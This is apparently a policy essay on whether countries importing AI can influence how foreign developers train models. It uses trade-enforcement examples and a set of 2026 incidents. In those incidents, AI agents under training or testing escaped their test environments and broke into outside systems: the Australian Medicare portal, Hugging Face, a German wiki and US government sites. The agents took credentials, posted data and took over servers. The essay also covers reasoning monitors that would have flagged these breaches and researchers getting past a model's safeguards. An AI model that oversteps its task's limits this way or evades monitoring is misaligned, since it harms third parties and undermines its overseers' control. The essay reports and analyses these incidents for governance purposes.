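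Safety rules that bind only the company building the final application can also backfire. Researchers writing in Fast Company Middle East analysed how that company and the maker of the underlying model respond to each other. They found that if the rule sets a weak minimum, no higher than the safety level the two firms would have reached anyway, the application company complies, but the model maker may cut its own safety spending by more than the application company adds. The final product is then less safe than it would be with no rule. This happens only when the minimum is weak, but it gives importing countries some interest in the model maker's conduct even where the harm comes with the product.

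Whether changing how AI is made would reduce the harm depends partly on when the change applies. Trager and colleagues argue that a model is harder to contain once it has been trained, and that training needs far more computing power than running the model. Few organisations can therefore do the training, which makes it the easiest stage to supervise. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced AI, so better practice in those two countries could cover most of the activity that concerns other countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that American law should regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such rules could cover how a company secures its computers even if it never releases the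 models on them.

Competition may reduce what such rules achieve. Suppose a dangerous capability would cause $4 billion of harm a year, and a cautious developer declines to create it. If a less cautious rival creates it six months later, the first developer's restraint has avoided $2 billion of harm in total, not $4 billion every year. An importing country's stake in one developer's decision may then be much smaller than its stake in an agreement that covers both developers.

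A cautious developer or government may also withhold a model from foreigners, which may leave them worse off. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes states that build no advanced models of their own and could lose access to the best ones for defence, while attackers keep capabilities close to the frontier. Such a country would gain if the developer guarded its weights better, but could lose if the developer or its government responded to the same danger by restricting the model to domestic customers.

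## The view that a stake without leverage changes little

A country can have good reason to want safer AI training abroad but no way to get it. An importing government's usual remedy is to refuse the product. On this view, refusal protects against harm that arrives with the product but not against harm from how a foreign company makes it. Someone who holds this view can accept that this second kind of harm crosses borders and still doubt that the importing country's stake will change what the developer does.

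### What a ban removes and what it leaves

A government that blocks a model because its developer contains training runs poorly stops its own people from using the model, but the training continues abroad. A model that escapes, or a thief with a copy of the weights, can still reach computers in the country that imposed the ban. Similarly, banning cars with dirty exhausts keeps their fumes off a country's streets, but banning clean cars from a factory whose smoke drifts over the border doesn't stop the smoke, because the factory goes on making cars for everyone else.

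The example of the invented $1 billion safety measure shows how this affects a government's choices. The measure would avoid $4 billion of expected harm a year, including $0.2 billion in a country that bears 5 per cent of it. Suppose people and firms in that country would lose $0.6 billion a year without the model. Suppose also that use of a different model inside the country causes $0.8 billion of damage a year. The table shows the country's yearly loss in each case, in billions of dollars.

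| Government's choice | Harm comes from use at home | Harm comes from training abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ban the model | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A ban leaves the country $0.2 billion better off if the harm comes from use. If the harm comes from foreign training, the country gives up $0.6 billion of benefits under a ban and still bears the $0.2 billion of harm.

The government wants the threat of losing the market to make the developer adopt the measure, so that it never has to impose the ban. But if the developer refuses, the government must either back down and lose $0.2 billion or impose the ban and lose $0.8 billion. The developer can work this out too, so it has little reason to believe the threat. A threat to ban the model that does harm through use is easy to believe, because the government would gain by carrying it out.

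A ban might reduce foreign training a little, since a developer with fewer customers has less money for its next model. But in this example the threat of a ban would still not be credible, because even if the ban ended the harm completely, the country would save $0.2 billion at a cost of $0.6 billion.

### One training run for every market

The best reply to this argument is that a developer trains one flagship model for all markets. If it properly isolates its training computers to satisfy one country, every other country gets the same protection. The importing country only has to make compliance worth more to the developer than refusal, which it can do without persuading the home government.

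The developer will comply if the profit it would lose by refusing exceeds the cost of the measure, minus whatever the measure saves it. Ignoring those savings, a developer that earns $0.3 billion a year in the 5 per cent country will not spend $1 billion to keep that profit. If five such countries make the same demand together, the developer could lose $1.5 billion, so it will comply if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that they will follow through.

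However, a single training run makes the demand more expensive to meet. A carmaker facing California's exhaust rules could have fitted cleaner engines only to the cars it sold there, so its costs would have risen with its Californian sales. An AI developer pays the full $1 billion whether the demand comes from one small market or from fifty. Small countries therefore have less influence over training than their share of sales would suggest, while a large market, or a group of countries, can change practice everywhere.

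A home government has its own reasons to require cheap precautions. If it bears 20 per cent of a $4 billion harm, it would require any precaution that prevents the harm for less than $0.8 billion. The developer would not pay more than that to keep a market worth $0.3 billion, so the importing country could not secure the precautions that the home government neglects. When the harm is smaller, the developer is easier to persuade, but the importing country has less to gain. If a measure costs $0.2 billion and avoids $0.5 billion of harm, the home country would save only $0.1 billion and would not require it. The developer would adopt it to keep a $0.3 billion market, but the importing country would have to risk losing use worth $0.6 billion to avoid $25 million of harm.

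A developer may also be able to follow an importing country's rule for some models and not others. If the rule covers only the models on sale there, the company can sell an older model, or train a smaller one under strict conditions, and handle its most capable model as before. It may never release its riskiest model. To prevent this, the country would have to make market access depend on how the company treats all its models, including those it uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that American law regulate large developers rather than particular models, and the same approach would close this gap for an importer. But the importer would then be claiming a say over systems its people cannot buy, which supporters of home control reject.

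### Making the threat believable

A government can commit itself to a ban in advance. If a minister decides case by case, the $0.6 billion loss counts against a ban every time. If a statute automatically excludes the model until its developer shows that it meets the standard, someone has to win a vote to let it in without that proof. The threat becomes believable once changing the law would be harder for the government than accepting the loss.

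Under such a law, the country gains $0.2 billion if the developer complies and loses $0.6 billion if the developer refuses, so the law is worth passing only if the chance of compliance is above 75 per cent. Five similar countries acting together would gain $1 billion or lose $3 billion between them, so the threshold is the same, but the developer is more likely to comply when they act as a group.

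It also tempts each country to stay out. Four of the five countries would put $1.2 billion at stake, which is still more than the measure costs, so each country would prefer to be protected while the other four take the risk. With only four members, none can leave without losing the protection, because the remaining three would put $0.9 billion at stake, which is less than the measure costs.

A threat to fine the developer can be easier to believe than a threat to ban its model, because a government that carries it out collects money and its people keep the model. Suppose each of the five countries fines the developer $0.25 billion a year for as long as it refuses the measure. The developer still earns $0.05 billion in each country after the fine, so it has no reason to leave, but the fines total $1.25 billion, more than the $1 billion the measure costs. This works only if the developer cannot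 pass the fines on to customers and its home government doesn't retaliate.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes a trade threat that worked without being carried out. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, and when the United States did not remove them, WTO rules allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida. They were due to begin in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might again be decisive. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date.

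Europe could have carried out its threat with little harm to itself, because shoppers could buy oranges elsewhere. A hospital that has built its records system around one AI model cannot switch as easily. Barrett also notes that neither side considered leaving the trade organisation, because both wanted to keep its benefits. No comparable body yet gives AI developers' home countries benefits they would hate to lose.

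### Ozone and carbon

Two environmental treaties, one with trade penalties and one without, show what happens when countries try to limit a harm that crosses borders. In both cases, a country could not protect itself by refusing imports, because the damage reached it through the atmosphere.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and air conditioners and damage the ozone layer wherever people release them. The treaty's trade clause, published by the United Nations Environment Programme as *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1 January 1990 and exports to non-members from 1 January 1993. A non-member that kept to the treaty's limits and reported its data could be exempted, so a country could escape the ban by changing its conduct without joining.

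The treaty is widely regarded as a success. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* says people credit it with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes the result partly to credible sanctions. Besides the trade ban, the inducements included technical help and, for members that qualified, financial aid, as the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes.

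The threat was believable because the countries making it had promised to give up CFCs anyway. They lost little by refusing foreign ones, and the ban protected their own firms from competitors under no such limits. The United States, which was inside the treaty, had banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978, long before the treaty, according to an OECD paper on the protocol. Importers of AI are in a weaker position because they want to go on using the product, and the countries that make most of it would be the targets of their ban.

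The protocol also contained the beginnings of a process standard. Article 4 required members to decide by 1 January 1994 whether they could restrict goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronic parts cleaned with them. In 1993, UNEP's *Decision V/17* declared such a ban "not feasible" at that stage and asked the treaty's technical panel to keep the question under review. Even in the most successful case of trade enforcement, members banned the substance and goods containing it much more readily than goods whose production history they could not see.

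Carbon dioxide emissions kept rising while countries faced no penalty for staying out of efforts to cut them. A conference in Toronto in 1988 called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's emissions by 2005, but Barrett reports that by 2004 emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target on their own, and none did. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. A home country is in a similar position when it pays for an AI safety measure that mostly protects foreigners.

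The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on richer countries' emissions but had no effective way to enforce them. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 percentage points above its target. In a lecture reported by IIASA (2014), an Austrian research institute, the economist William Nordhaus explained that "there were no penalties for dropping out."

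Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would cut emissions and impose trade penalties on countries that did not join, and tested the idea in an economic model in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Without penalties, only coalitions whose members cut emissions very little hold together. With small penalties, a large coalition forms and lasts. This result comes from a model rather than experience, but it is evidence against the claim that a threat must be drastic to work, and members can afford to impose a small penalty year after year.

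A club of AI importers would have trouble copying a climate club. A country outside a climate club can lose sales across its trade with every member, but a club that penalises only AI is limited to one product, which its members cannot easily replace. Widening the penalty to other American or Chinese goods would give the importers more leverage, but it would also turn a dispute over safety in AI laboratories into a trade war with their largest trading partners.

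### Certifying countries instead of products

A country that penalizes a production method needs a way to tell which goods were made with it. Barrett explains that this is difficult for carbon because two identical products from the same country may have caused very different emissions, depending for example on how the factory got its electricity. But he adds that trade restrictions meant to bring countries into a treaty can be "blunt by design", because their purpose is to apply pressure, not to measure each product.

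The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose is blunt in this way, because members would refuse AI from any country whose government lacked a certificate. A customs officer would need to know only where a model was trained, not how. A developer could not avoid the rule by making a special model for export, because the certificate would depend on how its government supervises everything the developer does.

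Civil aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet the same standards. Here too, a country loses little by barring an airline, since passengers can fly with another.

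Trager and colleagues propose making the threat of import restrictions credible by requiring each member to write them into its own law before it can obtain its certificate. Enforcing an agreement normally requires some government to take on the burden of punishing an offender, and each waits for another to do it. Under this rule, punishment would follow unless governments acted together to prevent it. They suggest that a small group could start and admit others later, and they cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

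They acknowledge that software is harder for border officials to control than aircraft or steel, and that asking countries to legislate before they join takes more political will at the start. They also acknowledge that if one key state left, others might follow, and the scheme could shrink to a weaker version or collapse.

The United States and China matter most. If both joined, each would have reason to supervise its developers to keep access to the other members' markets, and the importing countries would have most of what they want. If both stayed out, members who followed the rule would lose access to nearly all the most capable models at once. The 5 per cent country would then lose far more than $0.6 billion, because it could not turn to a rival supplier. A group that started with only the importers would have to accept that loss or begin with fines. No such group exists, though Australia,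 Britain and the European Union have begun to set their own conditions.

Governments could also use export controls to get other countries to join an AI agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let only members buy AI chips, and its notes suggest that members could, if necessary, stop outsiders from renting chips or using models over the internet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise would allow only compliant countries to import the best chips. It points out that many steps in making them depend on a single company, whereas each of the goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. It concedes that such controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need less computing power.

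An importing country that hosts one of those single suppliers has leverage regardless of how many of its people use AI. Most importers host none. The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, so the United States could use this kind of enforcement against most countries.

### When the home country closes the market first

In June 2026 the home country used its control over access before any importer had tried to use theirs. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm that Friday to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including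 its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it switched off both Fable and Mythos for everyone because it could not check customers' nationality. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for some American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners' access to Mythos still depended on further talks with the government.

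The US government gained a lot in those 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work already under way. Bove (2026) reports in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

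Other governments had no part in the decision. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that Washington published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies, and that customers abroad usually had no contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government because its Canadian teams had lost access.

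This is discouraging for an importing country that hopes to use its market as leverage. The most it can threaten is to cut a developer off from its customers there, and the developer's own government has now cut it off from every foreign market at once. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. If an importer demanded something that Washington forbade, the developer would very probably obey Washington. The American government could also respond to an import condition by withdrawing the model from the importing country, which would then suffer the $0.6 billion loss without having chosen to.

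Washington cannot do this freely. The order also cut off American customers, which made it hard to keep in place, and lawyers disputed whether export law covered the use of a model running on American computers. A later order might be easier to limit to foreigners, because Anthropic's privacy policy now allows it to collect data on citizenship. We can also learn little from the episode about whether importers could influence training, because the dispute was over the safeguards on a finished product. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, and the order did not make the next training run safer.

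Importing countries have some influence that does not rest on threats. Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before release. A developer may welcome such testing because it finds faults early and reassures customers. But the developer can stop inviting outside testers, and Britain's part in the testing did not prevent British users from losing access on 12 June.

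The shutdown may eventually strengthen importers by giving them a reason to depend less on any one supplier. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh advises companies to plan for a model becoming unavailable and to consider building in alternatives. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares the shutdown with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. If a good alternative reduced the 5 per cent country's loss from a ban to $0.1 billion, a law threatening a ban would need only a one-in-three chance of success to be worth passing, instead of three in four.

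Building that alternative is harder for AI than it was for satellites, because the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. Most countries can more realistically run a model that someone else trained and published. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, whose weights anyone could download once released. In a test by British and American government institutes, it broke through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Such a model would make an American shutdown less painful. But a country that switched to it in protest at American training methods would still be exposed to accidents in American laboratories, and would be rewarding a Chinese developer whose methods it had no more power to inspect.

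## Where the harm from misbehaving models in training and internal use has landed

On 19 June 2026 an unreleased AI agent from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not plan to sell this one, so no rule about products on the Australian market could have kept it out. Models still in training or testing reached other people's computers in several other cases in 2026, so it is possible to check where the harm fell.

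### The Medicare portal

Services Australia administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It also runs a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on health spending. Officials said the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

OpenAI had asked the model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company saying that such questions train a model to find and analyse public information. The model had trouble finding the answer, so it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal and got in.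 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports this sequence, based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

Press accounts differ on what OpenAI was doing at the time. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* calls it a training exercise in one place and an evaluation in another. Information Age at first described OpenAI as conducting research into medicine spending, which implied that its staff wanted the figure for their own work. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says it happened "during internal training and evaluation", without separating the two. On that account, the model was still in development and the question was an exercise, so this was not internal deployment. Under Pistillo's reading of the European Union's AI Act, the Act would probably not have covered the model even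 if the portal had been in the EU. To apply the Act, a regulator would have had to argue that giving a model access to the live internet counts as testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does not exempt.

The model ran commands and wrote files on the portal's server, read source code, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed any patient or client records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the portal "non-sensitive" and the intrusion "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor".

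OpenAI recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after discovering it. The email went to an address the public uses to report security flaws, and the agency's staff first saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Albanese's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email, and he told the public on 24 September.

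The email also understated what had happened. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reproduces its opening, which calls the incident a "security vulnerability" that OpenAI had come across while reviewing its model's activity. The email said the review had found no evidence of access to credentials, so an agency relying on it would have had no reason to change its passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved.

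OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited to tell those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it should have told them much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

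The company's review found less serious activity at four more Australian bodies. Agents obtained configuration details and activity logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and configuration details and survey totals from a Victorian health reporting system. At the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service, a model worked out details of a database that the service had not meant to make public. The material that agents downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. Marles said in September that the agents' dealings with three of these sites appeared "entirely normal", but OpenAI gave its fuller account days later, so the government's first assessment relied on incomplete information.

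### Other cases in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is the worst case OpenAI has found among its own models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. Hugging Face, based in New York, hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models that had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. The agents ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials to the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset.

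Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of its own AI and announced it on 16 July. It did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI linked the attack to its model on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune (2026).

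OpenAI's agents had also taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

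On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, agents collected public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys but gathered only public data. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the AI evaluator Transluce separately found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* says Transluce also found misuse of Justice Department, Commerce Department and state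 government sites, but could not firmly trace some of it to OpenAI.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had such cases. CTech reports that the company disclosed in July that its models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. BOL News says recent tests of Google's models have raised similar doubts about safeguards, but it does not name any victims.

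OpenAI (2026) describes two further cases, in which outside testers ran the models. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing how well models could attack a simulated network and had given them internet access. It identified nineteen events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them, which involved real accounts and services on the internet, and another company's models caused the rest. In the second case, the testing company Irregular had connected its test environment to the internet by mistake. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the real site and operated it with credentials it found.

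| Case | Stage | Where the model ran | Where the victim was | Known damage | Delay before notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Training and evaluation | OpenAI's research environment | Australia | Loss of internal files and credentials; no patient records | 83 days |
| Hugging Face | Evaluation | OpenAI's research environment | United States, with servers in four unnamed regions | Loss of some private data and credentials | 10 days, though the victim had already found the attack |
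| DSEwiki | Training or evaluation | Almost entirely Microsoft's cloud | Germany | About 17,000 unwanted posts | OpenAI confirmed it only after press reports |
| US federal websites | Training or evaluation | OpenAI's research environment | United States | Public data posted elsewhere; no known loss of non-public data | Incidents over the summer, disclosed on 25 September |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Testing | Test environments | — | Unauthorised access | Up to about three months before public disclosure |
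| UK AI Security Institute (OpenAI's model only) | Evaluation by a government tester | The institute's test network | Internet companies, including GitHub in the United States | Misuse of accounts and services; no known loss | The institute told OpenAI six days after detection |
| Irregular | Evaluation by a private tester | Irregular's test environment | — | Takeover of one website | — |

A dash means that the accounts above do not give the detail.

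These cases are a small part of the total. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The review continues, with roughly 50 petabytes of data to search, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

### Who bore the harm

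The Australian and German cases show that harm from AI development does not always stay in the home country. Australia was exposed because OpenAI had set a question about Victoria, and the model went to the best sources on Victoria, which are Australian government websites. This exposure did not come from buying OpenAI's products. Even if Australia had banned ChatGPT the year before, the agent would have had the same reason to visit the portal.

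This kind of exposure depends mostly on what a country puts online. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes OpenAI as saying some of the affected websites belong to governments, universities and public agencies, partly because research tasks lead models to authoritative sources. A country that publishes good statistics therefore attracts more visits from models, whether or not its people use them.

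The United States, OpenAI's home country, was also harmed, probably more severely than any other country. Hugging Face is American, and the attack on it was worse than anything OpenAI has reported in Australia. OpenAI's agents also caused an outage in the company's own systems on 4 July and took control of one of its research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI has since paused training twice and is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing past incidents.

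These losses support the claim that a developer has its own reasons to prevent accidents, but they did not lead the federal government to impose any rules. After the disclosures about federal websites, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". The companies' accord with the White House was voluntary, and OpenAI decided on its own to pause.

The named cases give no reliable figure for the home country's share of the harm. The nine victims of OpenAI's own training and testing named above are Hugging Face, the two US federal agencies, five Australian bodies and the German wiki. Three of the nine, or one third, are American. But the five Australian names are public largely because Australia's government announced the Medicare breach and its parliament held an inquiry. Without them, the American share would be three out of four. Weighting the cases by severity would also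 raise the American share, because of the harm to Hugging Face.

Some harm has no clear location. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed images of users that its models had posted to hosting sites, and has found that agents sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The people in the images could live anywhere OpenAI has users.

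In the British tests, a government institute in an importing country was evaluating American models when one of them misused an account on GitHub, an American company. Importing countries that test foreign models for safety can therefore cause cross-border harm themselves. The institute detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, much sooner than OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach, and contained it within about an hour.

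### Whether better practice would have helped

An importing country has a stake only if a change in the developer's conduct would reduce the harm. The evidence that it would is fairly strong, though most of it comes from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, the company repeated the hacking test with the software and instructions that surround its models in the public version of ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also concluded that its current monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

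OpenAI calculated these figures after improving its monitoring with what it learned from the attack, so the monitoring might miss a different kind of failure. The figures also concern a hacking test, which makes them weaker evidence about a model looking up medicine spending. Even so, OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have caught the Medicare intrusion too. It has also cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and now gives models stored copies of web pages. If that control works, an agent in those environments cannot break into a foreign portal while looking for a statistic.

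When the attack happened, OpenAI already used many of these protections for paying customers but had not extended them to all its internal tests, where an accident would mostly affect outsiders. One would expect this of a company that pays more attention to harm to its customers than to harm to strangers. A more innocent explanation is that the company has to remove some safeguards to test what a model can do at its most dangerous. But this does not explain the lack of monitoring, since staff can watch a model's reasoning without making it less capable.

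Early warnings also failed to reach the right people. Members of an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI says some early signals should have led it to act sooner. It has since set clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run, an inexpensive precaution by the standards of AI development.

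None of the cases in the table clearly involves internal deployment. This may be because OpenAI was already monitoring most of its staff's use of coding agents before July, or because its search covered training and evaluation runs and so would have missed such cases. The evidence so far is about training and testing, so the risk from internal use remains largely unmeasured.

### What late notice costs

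Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff and AI tools, found its intruders within days, while Services Australia did not find its intruder. How likely a victim is to notice an attack depends on the victim's expertise and on how disruptive the attack is. Many public agencies in importing countries have less expertise than Hugging Face.

The flaw in the Medicare portal remained open to anyone else who found it during the 83 days before OpenAI's email. OpenAI had certainly recorded the incident by 12 August, and writing then would have shortened that period by about a month. The other 54 days passed before that date because the company had no monitoring that caught the break-in at the time. A rule requiring prompt notice after discovery would therefore have removed at most about a third of the delay. Removing the rest would have required better monitoring, which is part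 of how OpenAI runs its training.

Australia learned of the Medicare break-in partly because an American company, Hugging Face, had also been attacked. OpenAI began reviewing its past runs after the Hugging Face attack and found the break-in. If the only victims had been foreign agencies that noticed nothing, OpenAI would have had less reason to review its past runs.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian committee that they would welcome a duty to report such incidents, which the government is considering.

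### Whether small accidents predict large ones

The known damage is small compared with the disasters that motivate most of the argument about cross-border harm. Nobody has reported a death, a failed hospital system or a large financial loss from any of these cases. Supporters of home control can fairly say that a copied file in a statistics portal does not justify foreign rules on how American companies train their models.

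However, the damage was less than the agents' access would have allowed. At Hugging Face, they gained administrator-level control of several groups of servers and collected credentials for databases and cloud services. Someone who wanted to destroy data or spread malicious software could have done far more with that access. The agents did not, apparently because they were looking for answers to a test. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. In Australia, the damage stayed small partly because Services Australia kept personal records on a separate system, a precaution OpenAI had no part in.

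If the agents' narrow aims limited the damage, their aims in future cases matter a great deal. This makes the Irregular case worrying, even though it did little damage. The model mistook a real website for part of an exercise in attacking websites, so its assigned task was itself harmful to the victim. A model told to shut down a simulated power company could do more damage if it mistook a real company for the simulated one. That would take several failures at once, and power grids generally have better defenses than an old statistics portal. Even Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated".

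We cannot tell from the number of cases so far how likely a disaster is. Suppose each of *N* independent incidents has the same probability *p* of turning into a disaster. The probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For 100 incidents, this is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 per cent. A hundred incidents without a disaster would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the risk per incident is below 3 per cent, but little evidence that it is below 1 per cent. If a disaster would cost $1 billion, a 1 per cent risk means an expected loss of $10 million per incident, probably far more than the visible damage in Australia.

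The organisations that OpenAI notified also can't be counted as 100 independent trials, because one group of agents working on related tasks may have affected many of them. If there were only ten independent episodes, the same calculation would rule out only a risk above about 26 per cent per episode. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of the actual risk. That risk could be close to zero, but a short run of minor accidents gives little reassurance that it is.

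Past incidents are also an uncertain guide because both the models and the precautions are changing. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including ones whose weights anyone can download, will soon match those that attacked Hugging Face. More developers could then have an accident of this kind. Meanwhile, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and it has told staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. To estimate its risk in 2027, an importing country would need to know whether such precautions keep up with the models and whether other developers have adopted them.

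### Which cases become public

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from somebody looking for them. OpenAI appears repeatedly above because it has searched a large volume of records and reported many cases. A developer that has not searched would have nothing to report, however badly its models behaved. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. That is more informative than no statement, but outsiders cannot easily check it.

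OpenAI's disclosures are also selective, because it generally withholds names and other identifying details where it thinks this is necessary to protect a victim, and lets the victim decide whether to go public. A company may prefer to keep quiet about a break-in, while a government may have to answer questions about one in parliament. This probably makes public agencies, and countries with active legislatures, look more exposed than they are. Importing governments therefore cannot tell from public sources how many of the 100 or so organisations are in their own countries.

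Selective reporting can also make the problem look worse than it is. OpenAI says it prioritizes cases where its models may have got past security controls or disrupted a service, so the cases it has already reported may be worse than those still to come. A disaster such as a long hospital shutdown would also be hard to hide, so the lack of any on record is better evidence that none has happened than a lack of reports would be for minor break-ins.

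Stolen secrets are harder to notice than disruption, because a model can copy a secret without interrupting anything. Services Australia ran its portal for almost three months without noticing that an agent had taken its credentials. If a model copied something more valuable from a foreign company or ministry, the victim might learn of it only if the developer searched its own records, recognised what it had found and chose to tell the victim.

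## Who bears the loss when model weights are stolen

A model's weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Copying them leaves the original files in place, so the developer can go on serving customers without knowing that they were stolen. A thief can also take a model before its release.

### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs hardware and the model's architecture (the design of the network that the weights fit into), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

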